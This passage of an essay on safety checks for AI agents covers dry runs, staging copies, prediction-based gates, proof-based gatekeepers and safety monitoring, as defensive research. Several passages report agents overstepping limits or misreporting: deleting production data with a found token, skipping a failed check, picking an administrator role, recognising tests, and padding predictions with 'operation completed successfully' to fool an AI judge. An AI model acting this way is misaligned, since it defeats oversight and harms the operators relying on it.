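The other two agents can also use dry runs. For the office agent, a dry run is a draft that shows the recipients, the text, the payment amount and the balance afterward. A laboratory can run a new protocol with water, which reveals wrong positions and volumes but not chemical reactions.

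### Staging copies

A staging copy is a second version of a system, separate from the one customers use, where people can actually try a change. Software has an advantage over spacecraft here because the copy runs the same programs as the original, so nobody has to guess how a component will respond. Li and colleagues note that software usually comes with tests that are easy to run and repeat, while a program for a robot does not.

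Copies still differ from the original in size, traffic and connections. Suppose a database change locks a table while it runs. On a staging copy with 1,000 rows, the lock lasts half a second and nobody notices. If the time grows in proportion to the number of rows, the same change locks a table with 50 million rows for about seven hours, during which customers can't place orders. Comparing files wouldn't reveal the problem, because the command and the software are identical in both cases.

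The test copy must also be unable to affect the production system. The agent at PocketOS was working on a test system when it found the token that let it delete production data. Giving a test system real passwords creates a second way into production, with fewer checks.

The office agent's company can test the agent on a copy of its own accounting software, but it can't copy its bank, its customers or their mail systems. Banks and payment companies sometimes offer a practice version of their service that accepts the same messages without moving money. It is useful for checking that a payment request is well formed, but little help in checking that the supplier is genuine.

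### Outcomes predicted by a language model

Where no copy exists, a language model can predict what an action would do. ToolEmu, a 2023 research system, used a language model to imitate email programs, bank accounts and other tools, so researchers could look for dangerous behaviour without connecting an agent to the real tools. WebDreamer, from 2024, had a model describe the likely result of each possible action on a web page before the agent chose one.

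*Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) measured how closely such predictions match reality. Agents first carried out tasks in real environments, which gave 2,170 actions with known results. Language models then predicted the result of each action, and an AI judge scored each prediction against the real result on format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and completeness.

The best overall score was 58.7 out of 100, from a model the Qwen Team trained for this purpose. GPT-5.4 scored 58.3 without such training. The best scores by kind of action were 70.1 for calls to software tools, 68.5 for programming work, 59.2 for command-line terminals and 37.8 for web searches. The models did best on format and consistency and worst on factual accuracy, so some predictions that looked right were wrong. Newer models would probably score higher.

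These scores don't translate into error rates for a gate. The test is too lenient for that use in one respect, because it accepts any plausible number for details such as a process's identifier, which a predictor can't be expected to reproduce exactly. Whether an agent can safely stop process 18204 depends on what that process is.

The training also exposed a weakness in using one AI model to judge another. The Qwen Team's model learned to add phrases such as "operation completed successfully" to its predictions, which raised its scores without improving its accuracy. The team countered this partly with fixed rules that wording could not influence. A gate that relies on predicted outcomes would need similar protection, because false reassurance in a prediction can lead it to pass a command it should block.

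#### Do predictions make agents safer?

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested predictions as part of a gate. Four language models worked on digital tasks with rules about which tools, data and recipients they could use. Each model worked without predictions, with a predictor that it could consult if it chose, and with a gate that blocked actions the predictor considered too risky. Both scores run from 0 to 100:

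| Agent's model | Safety: no prediction | Safety: optional advice | Safety: gate | Completion: no prediction | Completion: gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 |

The gate improved safety for all four models by 3 to 10 points, though two of them completed noticeably less of their work. Optional advice made two models less safe. After consulting the predictor, the agents usually changed their next action, but rarely from an unsafe one to a safe one.

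The gate did worse on simulated household tasks. The share of tasks that ended in confirmed safe success rose from 20 to 33 percent for Gemini-3.7-Flash but fell for the other three models. The gate also used about 6.3 times as much text processing as the agent alone on the digital tasks and 3.2 times as much on the household ones.

Using a different model to predict the results of proposed actions does not guarantee a better check. By default, Zhao and colleagues had the same model propose the actions and predict their results. With Qwen3.5-27B, this gate raised safety by 8 points. When they tried two other models as predictors for Qwen3.5-27B's actions, the gate raised safety by about 3 and 4 points.

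Zhao and colleagues also reversed every prediction, so that the gate tended to block safe actions and admit risky ones. Qwen3.5-27B's safety score rose to 90.1, but its completion score fell to 13.7. An agent that gets almost nothing done has few chances to break a rule, so a safety score means little without a measure of completed work.

Another test replaced the prediction with a real trial. Before each action, the system ran it in a separate copy of the environment and checked the result against the safety rules. Qwen3.5-27B's safety score was 84.7, practically the same as its 85.1 with predicted outcomes. The trial correctly showed what a single action would do, but some violations came later in the task. This difference between checking one step and checking a whole task matters more than the exact scores.

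Several models also missed many more of the risky actions when they had to predict beyond the next step, even where their overall accuracy stayed fairly high. If 2 percent of actions are dangerous, a predictor that calls every action safe is 98 percent accurate but misses every dangerous one. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a review of 163 works, likewise argues that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety.

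Zhao and colleagues modelled their gate on *SafePred* (2026), a guardrail that did improve safety in its own tests. Its analysis of failures found that such a gate is limited by the predictor's reasoning and by the written policy it uses to judge outcomes. RoboGuard was also limited by its written policy, performing much worse on hazards that its three rules didn't describe.

### A reminder that loses a customer

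Suppose a company asks its office agent to collect overdue invoices. The agent prepares 40 final reminders, and the dry run lists every recipient, invoice and amount, for a total of £60,000. A program confirms that the addresses belong to the right customers and that all 40 invoices are unpaid. The agent then sends the messages to a staging copy of the mail system, where they arrive correctly formatted. A manager looks through the list and approves it.

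One customer has withheld £1,500 because of a faulty delivery. A salesperson had agreed by phone that the customer could wait for a replacement before paying. The customer reads the threat of legal action, decides the company can't be trusted, and moves a contract worth £200,000 a year to a competitor.

Every check gave a correct result. The dry run modelled the invoices and the messages, but not how the customer would read them. A better staging copy wouldn't have helped, because a staging copy contains no customers. A language model could have warned that some customers may be in dispute, a useful prompt to ask the sales team. It couldn't have identified this customer, because the telephone call was not on record.

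Physical systems that include people have the same gap. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that has covered a million miles without an intervention. If human drivers get used to such cars and start to drive more aggressively around them, the old record no longer supports the same estimate of safety. Rover teams don't have this problem, since nothing on Mars changes its behaviour in response to the rover's plans.

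### Gatekeepers with proofs

The most ambitious response to these gaps is to require a proof that an action is acceptable before it can take effect. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a family of designs with three parts:

- The world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world, including what its designers are unsure about.
- The safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
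- The verifier produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of harm, that other people can check.

Together these parts act as a gatekeeper between the AI system and the world. For example, a tank must never hold more than 950 litres. Its gauge shows 500 litres but may be off by up to 20 litres either way, and the inlet delivers between 4 and 5 litres a second. An agent asks to open the inlet for 80 seconds. In the worst case the tank ends with 520 + 5 × 80 = 920 litres, so the verifier can prove the action is safe. For 90 seconds the worst case is 970 litres, so the gatekeeper blocks the action, even though the most likely result is about 905 litres.

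The model in this example is imprecise, but the proof is still valid as long as the true values lie inside the stated ranges. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence by a co-author of the proposal, relies heavily on this point. A world model doesn't have to predict exactly what will happen, as long as the truth stays within the limits it gives.

The proof has an advantage over testing because it covers every case the model allows, not just those someone tried. It also holds regardless of the generator's motives, because a hostile agent's request has to meet the same limit as an honest one. Dalrymple and colleagues compare the change they want with the history of bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of engineering later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4 percent per decade.

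The defence adds several protections in case the world model is wrong. A monitor compares what happens with what the model allows and hands control to a simpler backup controller if the two disagree. The verifier can also approve actions for only a short period, after which the system shuts down or enters a safe mode unless it passes verification again. In one version, the verifier only has to show that the backup controller could still recover, which is very close to a predictive safety filter.

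#### Bengio's Scientist AI

Nobody can write equations for most of what an office agent does. For such cases, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposes a trained predictor in *Introducing LawZero*, an AI that can study people without imitating them and could judge whether another agent's proposed action is likely to cause harm.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give the rule for withholding an answer or action. Let *p* be the predicted probability of a defined harm if the system acts and *q* the probability if it abstains. The guardrail blocks the action when:

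ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)] − ln[*q* / (1 − *q*)] > α

Suppose the threshold α is 0.7, which roughly corresponds to doubling the odds of harm. An action that raises the probability of harm from 0.1 to 1 percent scores 2.3, so the guardrail blocks it. Because the guardrail compares acting with abstaining, it can also allow actions that reduce the danger in an emergency. If an overpressurised tank has a 30 percent chance of bursting with its relief valve shut and a 1 percent chance with the valve open, opening the valve has a negative score and passes. However, because the score is relative, an action that raises the probability of harm from 40 to 50 percent scores only 0.4 and also passes, so this threshold suits harms that are rare to begin with.

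The main worry about using an AI as a checker is that it might have its own goals. Bengio and colleagues would train their checker, a predictor, to explain a fixed set of data and never reward it for what happens after it answers. They argue that a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and that such predictors are rare among possible predictors and not favoured by the training. They prove, under stated assumptions, that training is very unlikely to produce one.

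The proof does not cover errors caused by too little data or computing power, or misuse by people. An important early step must separate facts about the world from claims that somebody made, but the paper does not give a finished method for doing this. In *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio co-leads, calls the result a formal case that rests on assumptions and proposes experiments to test them.

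#### The critics

Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that proofs apply to symbols, not to the world. Dickson gives the example of Perseverance's landing, for which JPL's engineers used a formal tool to rule out internal faults in the software. The proof didn't cover the hardware or the descent itself. By one estimate Dickson cites, software accounts for about a fifth of the risk of failure on Mars missions, so even perfect proofs about software would leave the rest.

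Dickson also doubts that anyone can measure the starting conditions well enough, or model what people will do with a message. The recipient of a chatbot's answer might ignore it, post it online or put it in a political speech, so a developer can't know in advance whose reactions to model.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used software-testing program, makes the simpler objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the proposal moves the problem without solving it, because somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather work out directly what could go wrong and keep formal proofs as one method among several.

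Some critics attack stronger claims than the proposal needs. A reader commenting on Dickson's essay points out that one suggested use was a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain listed pathogens. That guarantee doesn't require simulating the human body.

The disagreement is largely about whether anyone can give limits that are both true and narrow enough to be useful. They can for the tank and for many cloud settings, where a permission either allows a deletion or doesn't. They can't for the customer with the faulty delivery, because any true limit on that customer's reaction would have to include cancelling the contract. A gatekeeper would then have to block every reminder or leave customers' reactions out of the specification.

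#### The programme's present state

The main public attempt to build such a gatekeeper is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In the programme's original thesis, from early 2024, ARIA aimed to demonstrate AI with mathematical guarantees in safety-critical work. It hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers.

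In November 2025, ARIA stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI for the programme. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models were gaining the necessary abilities faster than expected. Ammann adds in the revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme has moved the £18 million meant for specialised AI into tools for writing and checking proofs. The first applications are in cybersecurity, and power grids, medical devices and other physical systems are to follow as the tools improve. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

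The change of course leaves the original claim untested for a general-purpose agent. It isn't evidence that gatekeepers can't work, since faster progress in AI was one of the reasons for it. Ammann also accepts part of Hatfield-Dodds's objection. As AI produces more of the proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to examine carefully.

Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start because the world model can be nearly complete. Ammann cites an earlier US programme in which formally verified software components withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. Verified software could also enforce the limits on a cloud agent's permissions, which the agent could otherwise bypass through a bug in the enforcing program.

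### When the generator works against the check

AI agents have worked against their checks in evaluations, and Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that models can recognise a test and adjust their behaviour. How much this weakens a pass in simulation depends on what the operators tested. If they simulate a fixed list of commands and then run exactly that list, the agent cannot change its behaviour afterwards. A script is less secure because it can contain a condition that makes it behave differently in the simulator, as the trapped-ion laboratory found. If the operators test the agent in a staging copy and then let it act freely, a pass may show only how it behaves when it detects a test.

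A simulation's past catch rate also stops being a useful forecast if the generator starts trying to evade the simulation. If a simulation caught 90 percent of the faults from a generator that wasn't trying to evade it, it will probably catch a similar share of similar faults in the future. But a generator that is trying to evade it will choose from the other 10 percent, so the catch rate could fall to zero even though the simulator hasn't changed.

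An agent can bypass a check without any hostile purpose. In an example that Anthropic adapted from its own incident log, a command to release new software failed a preliminary check, and the agent, trying to finish the job, tried again with an option that skips the check. A railway signaller who was just as determined couldn't have pulled a locked lever. The main reason to prefer barriers outside the agent's control is that the agent can't bypass them this way.

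### Verdicts

| Practice | Verdict | Measured | Inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interlocks and narrow permissions | Carry over as they are | DroneServer blocked all 62 commands to leave its geofence | Permissions outside the agent's control should protect servers and bank accounts equally well |
| Tying approval to exact content | Carries over as it is | No modified script passed on an old approval in the trapped-ion tests | The same method should work for cloud plans, payments and emails |
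| Written rules | Carry over with changes | RoboGuard authorised 39% of unsafe commands in other researchers' tests | The agent needs narrow commands, and free text needs another kind of review |
| Simulation | Carries over with changes for cloud and laboratory work; lacks a tested model where people react | Prediction gates improved safety for four of four models on digital tasks, but safe success for only one of four on household tasks | Staging copies should beat predictions where the copy is close to the original |
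| Human signoff | Carries over with changes | Testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands | Careful review of a few important plans should do better |
| Automated reviewers | Carry over with changes | Anthropic's reviewer stopped 89% of the same commands | Reviewers need state data from a source that the agent can't alter |
| Execution limits | Carry over with changes | Filters and limits have protected loaders and rovers | Caps on spending and deletion should limit losses in software |
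| Two-step commands | Depend on a separate party for the second step | One model returned DroneServer's confirmation code in ten of ten trials | Another program or person has to control the second step |
| Staged execution and recovery | Carry over as they are for most cloud work; often unavailable for email and payments | Three companies recovered deleted data, two of them from copies they didn't control | Tested backups should make many deletions reversible |

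Interlocks depend on the fewest conditions. They don't require time, a model of the whole system or a benign generator, but they work only if the agent can't change or bypass them. The agent therefore shouldn't choose its own permissions. Anthropic reports that Claude, when asked to set up read-only access to billing data, selected a role with full administrative control, and that the automated reviewer caught the mismatch.

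Signoff has to change most, because agents propose far more actions than a rover team does. It would be reasonable to reserve human signoff for a few actions with large or permanent effects, and to show the approver both the dry run and the action's purpose. The approver should also know what the records leave out, as the salesperson did in the example of the overdue invoices. The case for such careful review still rests on inference.

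Execution limits for general-purpose agents need different units from those for physical machines. A rover's software can measure tilt and wheel slip, while a payment system can count money and transactions. If the office agent can pay at most £5,000 a day, a faulty batch of invoices worth £60,000 can lose only £5,000 a day, which gives somebody time to notice. A cap on the number of deletions is less reliable, because the first resource deleted may be the most important database.

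Stopping is not always safe in software either. An office agent can safely pause between two emails, but a cloud agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave some customers' records in the old system and some in the new one. The operators then need either a transaction that cancels the whole move or a tested way to finish it.

Recovery helps the office agent least, because whether a refund or an apology works depends on the recipient. Sending the reminders in stages would help somewhat. If the company had sent five and waited two days, an angry reply from one customer might have led it to check the remaining 35 for disputes. But if the customer with the faulty delivery had been among the first five, the company would still have lost the contract.
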